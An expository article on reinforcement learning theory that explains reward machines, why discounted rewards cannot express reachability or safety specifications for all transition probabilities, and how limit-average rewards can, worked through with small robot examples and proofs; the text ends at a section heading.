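# Which temporal specifications reward machines can express, and the limits of limit-average rewards

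## What does it mean for rewards to express a temporal specification?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm looks for behaviour that maximizes some aggregate of these numbers. People who verify software and control systems usually describe a task with a temporal specification instead. This is a condition on the whole course of events, such as "reach the goal", "never crash" or "keep returning to the charger". A sequence of events either meets the condition or does not, so nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash.

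To apply a reward-maximising algorithm to a task stated as a specification, the designer must turn the specification into rewards. If the conversion is bad, the agent can collect the highest possible reward and still fail the task. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) make the problem precise enough for proofs by asking whether there are rewards such that every policy that maximises them also maximises the probability of meeting the specification. The answer depends on how one aggregates the rewards, how much memory the device that assigns them has, and what that device reads. An example with a three-state robot is enough to make these terms exact.

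### The robot and its environment

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a start state s₀, a finite set A of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

The robot starts in a *hall*. It can also be at its *charger*, one floor up, or lie at the foot of the stairs as a *wreck*. It has three actions:

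- From the hall, *stairs* leads to the charger with probability 0.9 and to the wreck with probability 0.1. At the charger, the same action brings the robot safely back to the hall.
- From the hall, *lift* leads to the charger with probability 0.2. Otherwise the lift is busy and the robot is still in the hall. At the charger, this action also brings the robot back to the hall.
- *Wait* leaves the robot where it is.

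A wreck stays a wreck whatever the action.

A policy is a rule that uses everything that has happened so far to choose the next action, possibly at random. A positional policy uses only the current state. A run is the infinite record of what happens, such as hall, lift, hall, lift, charger, wait, charger and so on. The MDP and the policy together determine the probability of every set of runs that matters here.

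Specifications describe states using propositions, which are named facts, and a labelling function L that gives the set of propositions true in each state. The robot example needs two propositions, b for "at the charger" and f for "fallen". The charger has the label {b}, the wreck has {f}, and the hall has the empty label ∅. The run above therefore produces the label sequence ∅, ∅, {b}, {b}, and so on. A specification is the set of infinite label sequences that count as acceptable, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that it produces a run whose label sequence is in that set.

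The designer of a learning system knows S, A, s₀ and L but not the probabilities P. The learning algorithm can get information about P only by putting the robot back at the start, trying actions and observing where the robot ends up.

### Kinds of specification

Four specifications appear throughout the subject. Reachability, written ◇b, requires b to hold at some time. The basic safety specification requires something to hold at every step. For the robot, this is □¬f, "never fallen". Recurrence, □◇b, requires b to hold infinitely often. Persistence, ◇□b, requires b to hold at every step from some time on. Five simple policies show how much these specifications can differ.

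| Policy | ◇b | □¬f | □◇b | ◇□b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall for ever | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the stairs, then wait at the charger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Try the lift until it comes, then wait at the charger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commute by lift for ever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Commute by stairs for ever | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lift is busy n times in a row with probability 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the robot reaches the charger with probability 1. In the last row, the robot survives n climbs with probability 0.9ⁿ, which also shrinks to zero, so a robot that climbs for ever falls with probability 1.

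Safety and liveness are the two broad families of specification, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions still in use. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite prefix whose every infinite continuation also violates it. For □¬f, the prefix ending at the first {f} is such a prefix. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence has an infinite continuation that satisfies it. The specifications ◇b, □◇b and ◇□b are liveness properties, because appending {b} forever to any finite sequence satisfies all three.

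Whether a property is a liveness property depends on all possible label sequences, including those that no run of a particular MDP can produce. For example, ◇b is a liveness property even though a wrecked robot will never charge again, because {f} followed by {b} is a valid label sequence. Many practical specifications combine safety and liveness. "Reach the charger, and do not fall before you get there" has a safety part (no fall before the charger) and a liveness part (reaching the charger at some time). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

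Liveness covers so many properties that a finer classification is useful. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) sorted properties by how often the good thing must happen: always, at least once, infinitely many times, or continuously from some point on. They named the last two recurrence and persistence. Negation exchanges these two, because saying that b does not hold infinitely often is the same as saying that b never holds after some point. Negation also exchanges safety and reachability, so maximising the probability of □¬f is the same as minimising the probability of ◇f. Manna and Pnueli also showed that recurrence and persistence are strictly higher in the hierarchy, meaning that any safety or reachability property can be restated as a property of either higher class, but not the reverse.

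### Temporal logic and automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for such conditions. Its formulas start from propositions and combine them with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "next" (○) and "until" (U). The formula ○φ requires φ to hold from the next step, and φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some time and φ to hold at every step before then. The other operators are abbreviations: ◇φ stands for "true U φ", and □φ for ¬◇¬φ.

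*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The same formula for the robot and its charger is (¬b) U (b ∧ ○□¬b), which means that b is false until it first holds and false from the next step on. The robot can satisfy this with probability 1 by taking the lift up, coming straight back and waiting in the hall. This requires memory, because the robot must act differently in the hall before and after the visit, even though the state is the same. A positional policy satisfies the formula with probability at most 0.09. It achieves this by always taking the stairs, which succeeds when the robot arrives on the first climb and falls on the second.

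An ω-regular objective is a property of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. The simplest such automaton, the Büchi automaton, reads the labels one at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the sequence if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states suffice for □◇b. The automaton is in the accepting state q₁ whenever the latest label contained b, and in q₀ otherwise. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but some Büchi automata have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, an automaton can check that b holds at every even-numbered step, but no LTL formula expresses exactly this property.

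An automaton is deterministic if its state and the next label allow only one move. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton may allow several, and it accepts if some sequence of moves succeeds. According to *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the documentation of the automata library Spot, nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise all ω-regular properties, while deterministic ones recognise exactly the recurrence class. Deterministic Büchi automata therefore cannot recognise ◇□b, because no finite prefix shows whether the last interruption of b has already happened.

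Determinism is worth keeping for rewards because a deterministic automaton can run alongside the robot, with each run of the robot corresponding to one run of the automaton. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that choosing the right move in a nondeterministic automaton may require knowledge of future events. They use a restricted class of nondeterministic automata that avoids this problem. Le and colleagues instead use deterministic Rabin automata, which have a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state of Aᵢ infinitely often and every state of Rᵢ only finitely often. The two-state automaton above recognises □◇b with the pair ({q₁}, ∅) and ◇□b with the pair ({q₁}, {q₀}).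 Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the ω-regular properties, so they are a convenient starting point for any general translation into rewards.

### What a reward machine reads

An ordinary reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition. It has no memory, so a transition earns the same reward regardless of when it occurs or what came before it.

Reward machines add a finite memory to the reward function. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced them with the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine has four states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, decoration broken, and coffee delivered. Entering the office earns a reward of 1 if the machine is in the "carrying coffee" state and 0 otherwise.

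A reward machine has a finite set U of states, a start state u₀, an update rule δᵤ that gives the next machine state, and a reward rule δᵣ that gives the reward. A machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. Because U is finite, a reward machine can distinguish histories only in ways a finite automaton could. It can record whether the robot has charged before, or whether it has charged zero, one or several times, but it cannot keep an unlimited count.

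Published definitions differ in what the two rules take as input.

| Device | Update rule reads | Reward rule reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward function | nothing (one state) | s, a, s′ |
| Reward machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 | label of s′ | s, a, s′ and the machine's old and new state |
| Reward machine, Alur and colleagues | s′ | s, a, s′ and the machine's state |
| Reward machine, Le and colleagues | s, a, s′ | s, a, s′ and the machine's state |
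| Abstract reward machine, Alur and colleagues | label of s′ | label of s′ and the machine's state |

Every update rule also takes the machine's current state as input. The three kinds of reward machine differ mostly in how they keep track of information. Le and colleagues note that a machine of the older type can imitate theirs by storing the previous environment state in its memory, though this requires more machine states.

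The abstract reward machine (ARM) is weaker than an ordinary reward machine because both of its rules depend only on labels. An ordinary reward machine can give different rewards for reaching the charger by stairs and by lift, but an ARM cannot, because both arrivals carry the label {b}. However, an ARM never refers to specific MDP states, so a designer can use the same ARM for a warehouse, an office or any other MDP with the same propositions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define almost the same object, called a "simple reward machine", but attach labels to transitions instead of states. Le and colleagues also attach labels to transitions, so they can specify that the robot should avoid a certain action.

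An ARM, as Alur and colleagues define it, reads the label of each state the robot enters, so it never reads the label of s₀. This makes no difference in the robot example, because the hall has an empty label. The definitions and the expressiveness results also assume that the labels are correct. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the agent is unsure which propositions hold, for instance because a camera lens is dirty, and is therefore also unsure of the machine's state.

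One example is a small ARM that we call the arrival machine. It has two states, u₀ for "not yet charged" and u₁ for "has charged". It gives a reward of 1 and moves to u₁ on the first label that contains b, and it gives a reward of 0 at every other step.

### Adding up the rewards

A reward machine turns each run into an infinite list of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, which has to be reduced to one number. Most of the theory uses one of two methods.

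The discounted sum uses a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where E is the expected value over the runs that π produces. Early rewards count most. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight.

The limit average is the long-run reward per step:

J(π) = lim inf, as t → ∞, of E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ].

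No finite stretch of the run affects the limit average, however long it is. The definition uses the lim inf because the running averages may not converge. Suppose the rewards come in blocks of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The running average then keeps moving between about 1/3 and about 2/3, and its lim inf is 1/3, the lowest value it keeps returning to.

The formula takes the expectation before the limit, and the order can change the result. If a policy tosses a coin at the start and produces either this list or the list with 0s and 1s exchanged, the expected reward at every step is 1/2, so the value is 1/2, although the lim inf along each run is 1/3. Such cases do not affect the best achievable value because, as Kazemi and colleagues recall, a finite MDP with bounded rewards always has an optimal policy whose average converges.

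The arrival machine shows that a reward machine expresses a specification only once we choose how to aggregate its rewards. Under the discounted sum with γ = 0.9, the policy that takes the stairs earns 0.9, while the policy that keeps trying the lift earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), about 0.71, because the delay reduces the reward. Under the limit average, both policies earn 0, and so does waiting in the hall forever, because a single reward of 1 averaged over t steps is at most 1/t, which tends to 0 as t grows. Every policy is then optimal, so the rewards carry no information about the task.

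### The product MDP

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current transition. With a reward machine, the reward also depends on the machine's memory, so the product MDP makes that memory part of the state. Each product state is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. When the robot takes action a and moves from s to s′, the pair moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′), where the update rule determines u′. This move still has probability P(s, a, s′), and a move to a pair with any other machine state has probability 0. The reward for the move is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), which is an ordinary reward on the larger MDP.

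Pairing the robot's three states with the arrival machine's two gives six pairs, but (charger, u₀) cannot occur because the machine moves to u₁ as soon as the robot arrives. The hall appears twice, as (hall, u₀) before the first charge and (hall, u₁) after it, so a positional policy on the product can act differently in the two. Kazemi and colleagues note that for discounted and average rewards, some positional policy on the product is optimal. In the original MDP, such a policy has finite memory, which is the machine's state.

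A program can use the product without knowing P, because it can take one step in the real environment, observe s′ and update the machine by its rule. The same construction works with an automaton in place of the reward machine. In the product of the MDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton, each pair of states records how far the specification has progressed, and the probability that a policy satisfies the specification equals the probability that its run in the product is accepting. Translating a specification into rewards usually starts with building this product and then choosing which of its transitions to reward.

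### The translation and the order of choices

Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving specification translation as a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the start state s₀, the labelling L and the specification φ, and returns a reward specification φ′. For every transition function P, every policy that is optimal for φ′ in the resulting MDP must also be optimal for φ. If φ′ uses discounting, the translation must supply the discount factor along with the reward machine.

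The definition requires every reward-optimal policy to maximise the satisfaction probability. This rules out giving the same reward for everything, since the robot that waits in the hall would then be optimal. A policy that maximises the satisfaction probability may still earn less than the maximum reward. For ◇b, a robot that delays for an hour before calling the lift is as good as one that calls it at once, but the rewards can be higher for the prompt robot. The definition also doesn't constrain policies that are only nearly reward-optimal.

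The definition is hard to satisfy mostly because the rewards must work for every transition function. Take the specification ◇b and the arrival machine with γ = 0.99. The stairs have a discounted value of 0.9, and the lift has a value of 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.99), about 0.96. The reward-optimal robot therefore takes the lift and reaches the charger with probability 1, as it should. Now suppose the lift comes with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2. Always choosing the lift still succeeds with probability 1, but its discounted value drops to about 0.50, so the reward-optimal robot takes the stairs. The same rewards now lead to the wrong choice, even though the states, actions and labels haven't changed. A designer who knew that the lift comes at least one time in ten could keep γ = 0.99. But the definition doesn't allow the designer to assume such a bound, and Alur and colleagues prove that for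 reachability, no choice of machine and discount factor works for every transition function.

One can ask for rewards in three different orders, and the requirement gets harder down the list:

- For every S, A, s₀, L and P, there are rewards that work.
- For every S, A, s₀ and L, there are rewards that work for every P.
- There is one ARM that works for every S, A, s₀, L and P.

The top line is easy to satisfy. A designer who knew P could compute an optimal policy and build a machine that gives reward 1 per step as long as the robot follows it and 0 after the first departure. That machine would encode the solution, so there would be nothing left to learn. The middle line is the optimality-preserving translation. The designer may use the floor plan, for instance by giving the machine more memory when the building has more rooms, but has to fix the rewards before learning anything about the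 probabilities. On the bottom line, the designer has to fix the rewards without seeing the floor plan either. An ARM that satisfied the bottom line would immediately give a translation, the one that always returns that ARM, but a translation need not give such an ARM.

Many of the later answers depend on this order. Alur and colleagues show that no single ARM with limit-average rewards expresses □◇b in all MDPs, but they state that their proof does not exclude a translation that picks a different ARM for each S, A, s₀ and L. What the machine reads is separate from when the designer chooses it. The two are easy to confuse because a designer must know the states before choosing a machine that names them. Le and colleagues' positive result for ω-regular objectives uses a machine that reads full transitions and is built for the given state space.

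## Why can discounted rewards not express even reachability or safety?

In the robot example, discounting with γ = 0.99 led to the wrong choice once the lift became rare. Alur and colleagues prove that every combination of reward machine and discount factor fails in this way for some transition probabilities. Their proof uses one small environment with fixed states, actions and labels.

### A fast route and a slow route

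The environment has four states: a start s₀, a goal s₁, a waiting state s₂ and a dead end s₃. Only the goal has the label {b}, and the specification is ◇b. The robot has one decision to make, at the start:

- The *fast route* leads straight to the goal with probability p and to the dead end otherwise.
- The *slow route* leads to the waiting state. From there, each further step reaches the goal with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot waiting.

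The goal and the dead end are both permanent. A randomised policy can only mix the two routes, so its value lies between theirs.

The fast route satisfies ◇b with probability p. The slow route satisfies it with probability 1 for every q above 0, like the policy of trying the lift until it comes. If q is 0, the slow route never succeeds.

Now take the arrival machine, which pays 1 for the first arrival. The fast route is worth p. The slow route pays nothing on its first step, which only brings the robot to the waiting state, so it is worth

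γq + γ²(1 − q)q + γ³(1 − q)²q + … = γq / (1 − γ + γq).

Let p be 0.8. The slow route is the right choice for every q above 0, so its value ought to be higher than 0.8.

| Value of the slow route | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| γ = 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With γ = 0.9, the robot wrongly takes the fast route even when q is 0.01. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this, but the error returns when q drops to 0.0001. In general, the robot takes the fast route whenever q is below 4(1 − γ)/γ, and this threshold is positive for every γ below 1.

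These probabilities are realistic. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, q = 0.0001 means an average wait of about 17 minutes, which is already too long for γ = 0.999.

One can also read the slow route's value in the table as the probability that the robot arrives before a random cut-off. Suppose that a run has a probability of 1 − γ of being cut off after each step. It then survives i steps with probability γⁱ, which is the weight that discounting gives to a reward at step i. With γ = 0.999, the cut-off comes after 1,000 steps on average, so a run usually survives a wait of 100 steps but almost never survives one of 10,000. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same random-horizon reading of a discounted reward for first arrival.

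So the arrival machine exactly expresses "reach the goal before a random deadline". Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, made such deadlines part of the specification language. Their version of "eventually b" requires b to hold within k steps, where k is random and each step has the same chance of being the last. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a discounted reward machine for every formula of a logic in which delay lowers the degree of satisfaction. Both approaches change the task, so neither translates ◇b itself into discounted rewards.

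### The proof for every machine

The arrival machine is only one candidate. Another could add a small reward for waiting in s₂, to make up for the delay. But the same rewards also have to work when q is 0, and then the robot must not wait. The proof starts from this case.

Suppose some reward machine and some γ work for all values of p and q. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, does not change the ranking of policies, so we can assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

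1. **The gap ε.** Let F be the discounted total for the run that goes straight to the goal and stays there, and W the total for the run that waits in s₂ for ever. Both numbers depend on the machine and γ, but not on p or q. When p = 1 and q = 0, the two routes produce exactly these two runs. The fast route then satisfies ◇b with probability 1 and the slow route with probability 0, so F must be larger than W. Call the difference ε.

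2. **The horizon t.** Choose t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. All rewards from step t onwards add up to at most γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …, which equals γᵗ/(1 − γ). A robot that is still waiting after t steps therefore collects at most W + ε/2 in total, even if it reaches the goal later and earns the maximum reward at every step from then on.

3. **The slow route.** Choose q above 0 but so small that the chance of reaching the goal within t steps is at most ε(1 − γ)/8. No run can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so these early arrivals add at most ε/8 to the expected total. The slow route is then worth at most W + ε/2 + ε/8, which is F − 3ε/8.

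4. **The fast route.** Choose p below 1 but so close to it that pF is at least F − ε/4. The fast route is worth at least pF, so it beats the slow route by at least ε/8.

With these values of p and q, every reward-optimal policy takes the fast route and reaches the goal with probability p, whereas the slow route reaches it with probability 1. This contradicts the assumption that the machine and γ work for all p and q.

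For the arrival machine with γ = 0.9, F is 1, W is 0 and ε is 1. The smallest suitable t is 29, and the recipe then allows q = 0.0004 and p = 0.8. The table shows that the machine already fails at much larger values of q. The recipe uses such a small q because it has to work against every possible machine, including one that gives large rewards for waiting.

The proof works because the probabilities are chosen last, after the designer has committed to a machine and a discount factor, which together determine ε and t. The underlying reason is that the discounted totals vary continuously with q, whereas the probability of ever reaching the goal by the slow route jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q rises above 0. Rewards that rank the routes correctly at q = 0 must therefore rank them wrongly for some values of q just above 0.

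### Why more memory does not help

The proof uses only the totals F and W for two particular runs and a bound on the size of the rewards, so it does not depend on how many states the machine has. Alur and colleagues point out that it therefore covers any rule that assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each finite history, including rules that no finite machine could implement. The proof also holds when the rewards depend on the exact state and action instead of only on labels.

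A finite reward machine that counts steps can cancel the discount only up to a fixed step. Let γ be 0.9, and let the machine give a reward of 0.9⁻ⁱ for a first arrival at step i, so that the discounted value is 1. Suppose it stops counting at step 100, where the reward is about 38,000, and gives the same reward for every later arrival. This machine ranks the routes correctly when q is 0.1. But when q is 0.0001, the robot has only a 1 per cent chance of arriving in the first 100 steps, and the slow route has a value of about 0.01. A longer count only moves the failure to smaller values of q.

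If rewards could grow without limit, they could cancel the discounting exactly, and the expected total would equal the probability of reaching the goal. The obstacle is therefore the combination of discounting with bounded rewards. A reward machine cannot avoid it because the machine has finitely many states and the MDP has finitely many transitions, so the machine can assign only finitely many different rewards.

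Memory does solve a different problem, which Littman and colleagues illustrated four years before the theorem. Their robot must reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action always takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other usually takes it safely to the goal, but with some slip probability the robot gets stuck in a bad state forever. The second action is better for every slip probability below 1. Their example uses a memoryless reward function with γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state. When the slip probability is 0.1, any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. When it is 0.3, no value of r does, because the total penalty for being stuck is r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r, and a 0.3 chance of that gives an expected penalty of 1.5r, compared with r for the first action.

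A reward machine can record whether the robot has touched a bad state and give a reward at the goal only if the robot has not. The action that passes through the bad state then gets no reward, so the other action is better for every slip probability below 1. This works because the only successful route takes a fixed, short time. In the four-state environment, the right route can take arbitrarily long, and recording the past does not shorten it.

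### The same argument for safety

Alur and colleagues remark that their proof is easy to modify for safety. The same four states work if b now marks a crash and the specification is □¬b. The former dead end is now a safe state. The fast route crashes at once with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot safe forever, while the slow route eventually crashes whenever q is above 0. The fast route is now the right choice because it avoids a crash with probability 1 − p.

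When p = 1 and q = 0, the fast route is certain to crash and the slow route never does, so this time W must exceed F by some ε. Choose t as before. Then make q small enough that the chance of a crash within t steps on the slow route is at most ε(1 − γ)/8, and p close enough to 1 that the chance 1 − p of reaching the refuge on the fast route is also at most ε(1 − γ)/8. The slow route is then worth at least W − 5ε/8 and the fast route at most F + ε/8. The slow route is therefore worth at least ε/4 more than the fast route, although it satisfies the specification with probability 0.

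The obvious reward machine for safety gives a reward of −1 for the first crash. With p = 0.8, q = 0.0001 and γ = 0.999, the expected discounted reward is −0.8 on the fast route and about −0.09 on the slow route. So a robot that maximises reward chooses the slow route, where it is certain to crash in the distant future, over the fast route, where it has a 20 per cent chance of never crashing.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar et al., 2026) uses this penalty for planning in environments where the robot sees only part of the state. It shows that for any policy, 1 plus the expected discounted reward tends to the probability of staying safe as the discount factor γ tends to 1. In the example, the slow route's value does tend to −1, but it drops below the fast route's −0.8 only when γ is above 0.99997. The paper's planner uses a discount factor of 0.95, but correctness does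 not rely on it, because a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a known model, then verifies that the finished controller is safe enough. That check requires the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner does not have.

### What the theorem leaves open

For a single known MDP, a large enough γ works. In the example with p = 0.8, the arrival machine gives the right answer whenever γ is above 4/(4 + q), which is about 0.9975 for q = 0.01 and 0.999975 for q = 0.0001.

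*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows why finite MDPs have such thresholds. The discounted value of a positional policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either identical or cross only finitely many times. Since there are only finitely many deterministic positional policies, there is a last crossing, after which the set of optimal policies stays the same as γ approaches 1. The paper calls this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. As γ tends to 1, the arrival machine's expected total tends to the probability of reaching the goal, so above the threshold its optimal policies are also optimal for ◇b.

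A designer who doesn't know the exact probabilities may still know that they are all multiples of 1/M for some whole number M. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the strongest general bound so far. It depends only on M, the number of states n and the largest absolute reward W, where the rewards are whole numbers. Any γ is safe if (1 − γ)/γ is smaller than

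1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C),

where C is the number of ways to choose ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ things from n + 1. For the four-state example with q = 0.0001, M is 10,000, and writing the expected rewards as whole numbers makes W equal to 8,000. The formula then asks for a γ within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to 1. The true threshold is far less extreme, but finding it requires knowing p and q.

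Allamigeon and colleagues also construct MDPs whose thresholds tend to 1 as M grows, while the number of states and the rewards stay fixed. For a finite list of known MDPs, the designer can take the largest threshold, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a finite set of reasoning problems. But the theorem concerns an infinite family of transition functions, whose thresholds come arbitrarily close to 1. Several published translations of LTL into discounted rewards are correct only if γ is large enough, and how large it must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

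The theorem does not apply to tasks with a fixed deadline. For "reach b within H steps", a reward machine can count the steps, remember whether b has held, and give a reward of 1 at the last step before the deadline if it has. Successful runs then have a return of γᴴ⁻¹ and all others a return of 0, so a policy's value is γᴴ⁻¹ times its satisfaction probability. This ranks policies correctly for every transition function and every γ. The same method works for any specification whose truth depends only on the first H labels, although the machine may need many states. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) notes that an environment that always stops after H steps has the same effect as a deadline in the specification.

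With a deadline, the proof fails at its third step. Making q tiny still lowers the value of the slow route, but it now also lowers the satisfaction probability, so the robot is right to take the fast route. A designer can also use a deadline to approximate ◇b, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. A policy that reaches the goal within H steps with probability 0.9 reaches it eventually with at least that probability. But for any fixed H, if q is small enough, the slow route nearly always misses the deadline, and the robot does better by taking the fast route, just as it does under discounting.

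## How do limit-average rewards express reachability and safety, and why is memory needed?

Under the limit average, a finite delay does not lower a run's value, because every finite stretch of the run has weight zero. This removes the problem that made discounting fail. But it also makes the arrival machine useless, because its single reward of 1 has weight zero too. Alur and colleagues solve this by continuing to give rewards after the robot arrives.

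### Two machines with two states

The reachability machine differs from the arrival machine in one place. Once the robot has charged, every later step earns 1 instead of 0.

| Machine state | Next label contains b | Next label does not contain b |
|---|---|---|
| u₀, "not yet charged" | reward 1, move to u₁ | reward 0, stay in u₀ |
| u₁, "has charged" | reward 1, stay in u₁ | reward 1, stay in u₁ |

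In u₁ the robot can leave the charger, or even fall down the stairs, and still earn 1 per step. This is correct for ◇b, because nothing that happens later can undo the visit.

Suppose a run earns 0 on each of its first k steps and 1 on every step after that. Its average over t steps is (t − k)/t for t ≥ k, which tends to 1 as t grows. If k is a million, the average is 0.5 after two million steps and 0.999 after a billion. A run that never reaches the charger has an average of 0. The limit average is therefore 1 if the run satisfies ◇b and 0 if it doesn't.

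Under any policy, the expected reward at a given step is the probability that the robot has reached the charger by then. This probability never decreases, and it converges to the probability of ever reaching the charger. The long-run average of a convergent sequence is its limit, so each policy's value equals its probability of satisfying the specification.

For safety, Alur and colleagues replace every reward r by 1 − r. With f in place of b, the robot then earns 1 per step until its first fall and 0 per step afterwards. The average over any number of steps is 1 minus the reachability machine's average for f, so a policy's value is 1 minus the probability of ever falling, which is the probability of satisfying □¬f.

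These two machines give optimality-preserving translations of reachability and safety into ARMs with limit-average rewards. They work even under the strictest requirement, that the designer fix the machine without seeing the floor plan or knowing any probabilities. They also do more than the definition of a translation requires. Because value and satisfaction probability are equal for every policy, a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best.

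The one exception to this equality arises because an ARM never reads the label of the start state. If the robot starts at the charger, the machine still requires another b. The translation remains correct, because every policy then satisfies ◇b with probability 1, so maximizing the reward cannot produce a wrong one. Similarly, if the start state has the label {f}, every policy violates □¬f, so all are equally good.

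### The fast and the slow route again

Take the four-state environment that defeated discounting, again with p = 0.8 for the fast route and a chance q of arriving at each further step of the slow one. With the reachability machine, the expected average reward on the fast route is 0.8 over any number of steps. On the slow route, the expected average over the first t steps is

1 − (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ) / (tq).

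| Slow route, averaged over | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 10,000,000 steps | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows resemble the table for discounting. Averaging over a fixed number of steps has the same defect as a fixed discount factor, because a small enough q always makes the slow route score lower than the fast one. With q = 0.0001, the slow route scores higher only after about 50,000 steps, or 83 minutes for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. In the limit, however, the slow route is worth 1 for every q above 0, so the reward-optimal robot takes it.

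The second step of the impossibility proof for discounting fails for the limit average, because there is no time after which the remaining rewards are too small to matter. The slow route's limit-average value is 0 when q = 0 and 1 whenever q > 0, the same as its satisfaction probability.

The safety machine also produces the right choice of route. When the goal marks a crash, it gives the fast route a value of 0.2 and the slow route a value of 0, so the reward-optimal robot now takes the fast route.

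### Tasks with several stages

The same method covers longer tasks if the machine has more states. For example, a robot might have to collect a parcel at A, deliver it to B at some later step, and avoid the wet floor at C until it has made the delivery. A small deterministic automaton can monitor this task.

| Monitor state | Label contains C | No C, but the place it needs | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
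| Needs A | go to "failed" | go to "needs B" | stay |
| Needs B | go to "failed" | go to "done" | stay |
| Done | stay | stay | stay |
| Failed | stay | stay | stay |

The reward is 1 for every step that ends in "done" and 0 otherwise. Completing the task means reaching the monitor state "done", so the argument for ◇b applies unchanged. A policy's value is therefore the probability that it completes the task. If the robot starts at A, the designer should start the machine in "needs B", because the machine will not read the first label. A translation may do this, since it knows the start state and its label.

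The construction does not depend on the task. If a finite automaton can recognise the finite prefixes that guarantee the robot's success, the machine gives a reward of 0 until such a prefix occurs and 1 at every step from then on. For a safety property, the automaton recognises the prefixes that guarantee failure, and the machine gives 1 until such a prefix occurs and 0 from then on. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, note that goals in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences, also reduce to reachability.

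The method also works for some properties that no finite prefix can confirm. Suppose the robot must also stay off the wet floor after the delivery. We only need to change the monitor so that a label containing C leads from "done" to "failed". A run then has a limit average of 1 if it completes the delivery and never touches C, and 0 otherwise. This works because the monitor changes state at most three times, and the reward stays constant after the last change. The probability of being in "done" can now fall as well as rise, so the step from runs to policies needs a more general argument. Le and colleagues use the dominated convergence theorem for this step in their own construction. The theorem implies that if the averages are bounded and converge on every run, the expected average converges to the expected limit.

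Under the limit average, a two-state reward machine expresses □¬f, a property that no finite history can confirm. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) is therefore too strong, for this reward criterion, when it states that reward machines cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. It also equates reward machines with regular expressions, which fairly describes what a machine can recognise in a finite history.

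### Why an ordinary reward function is not enough

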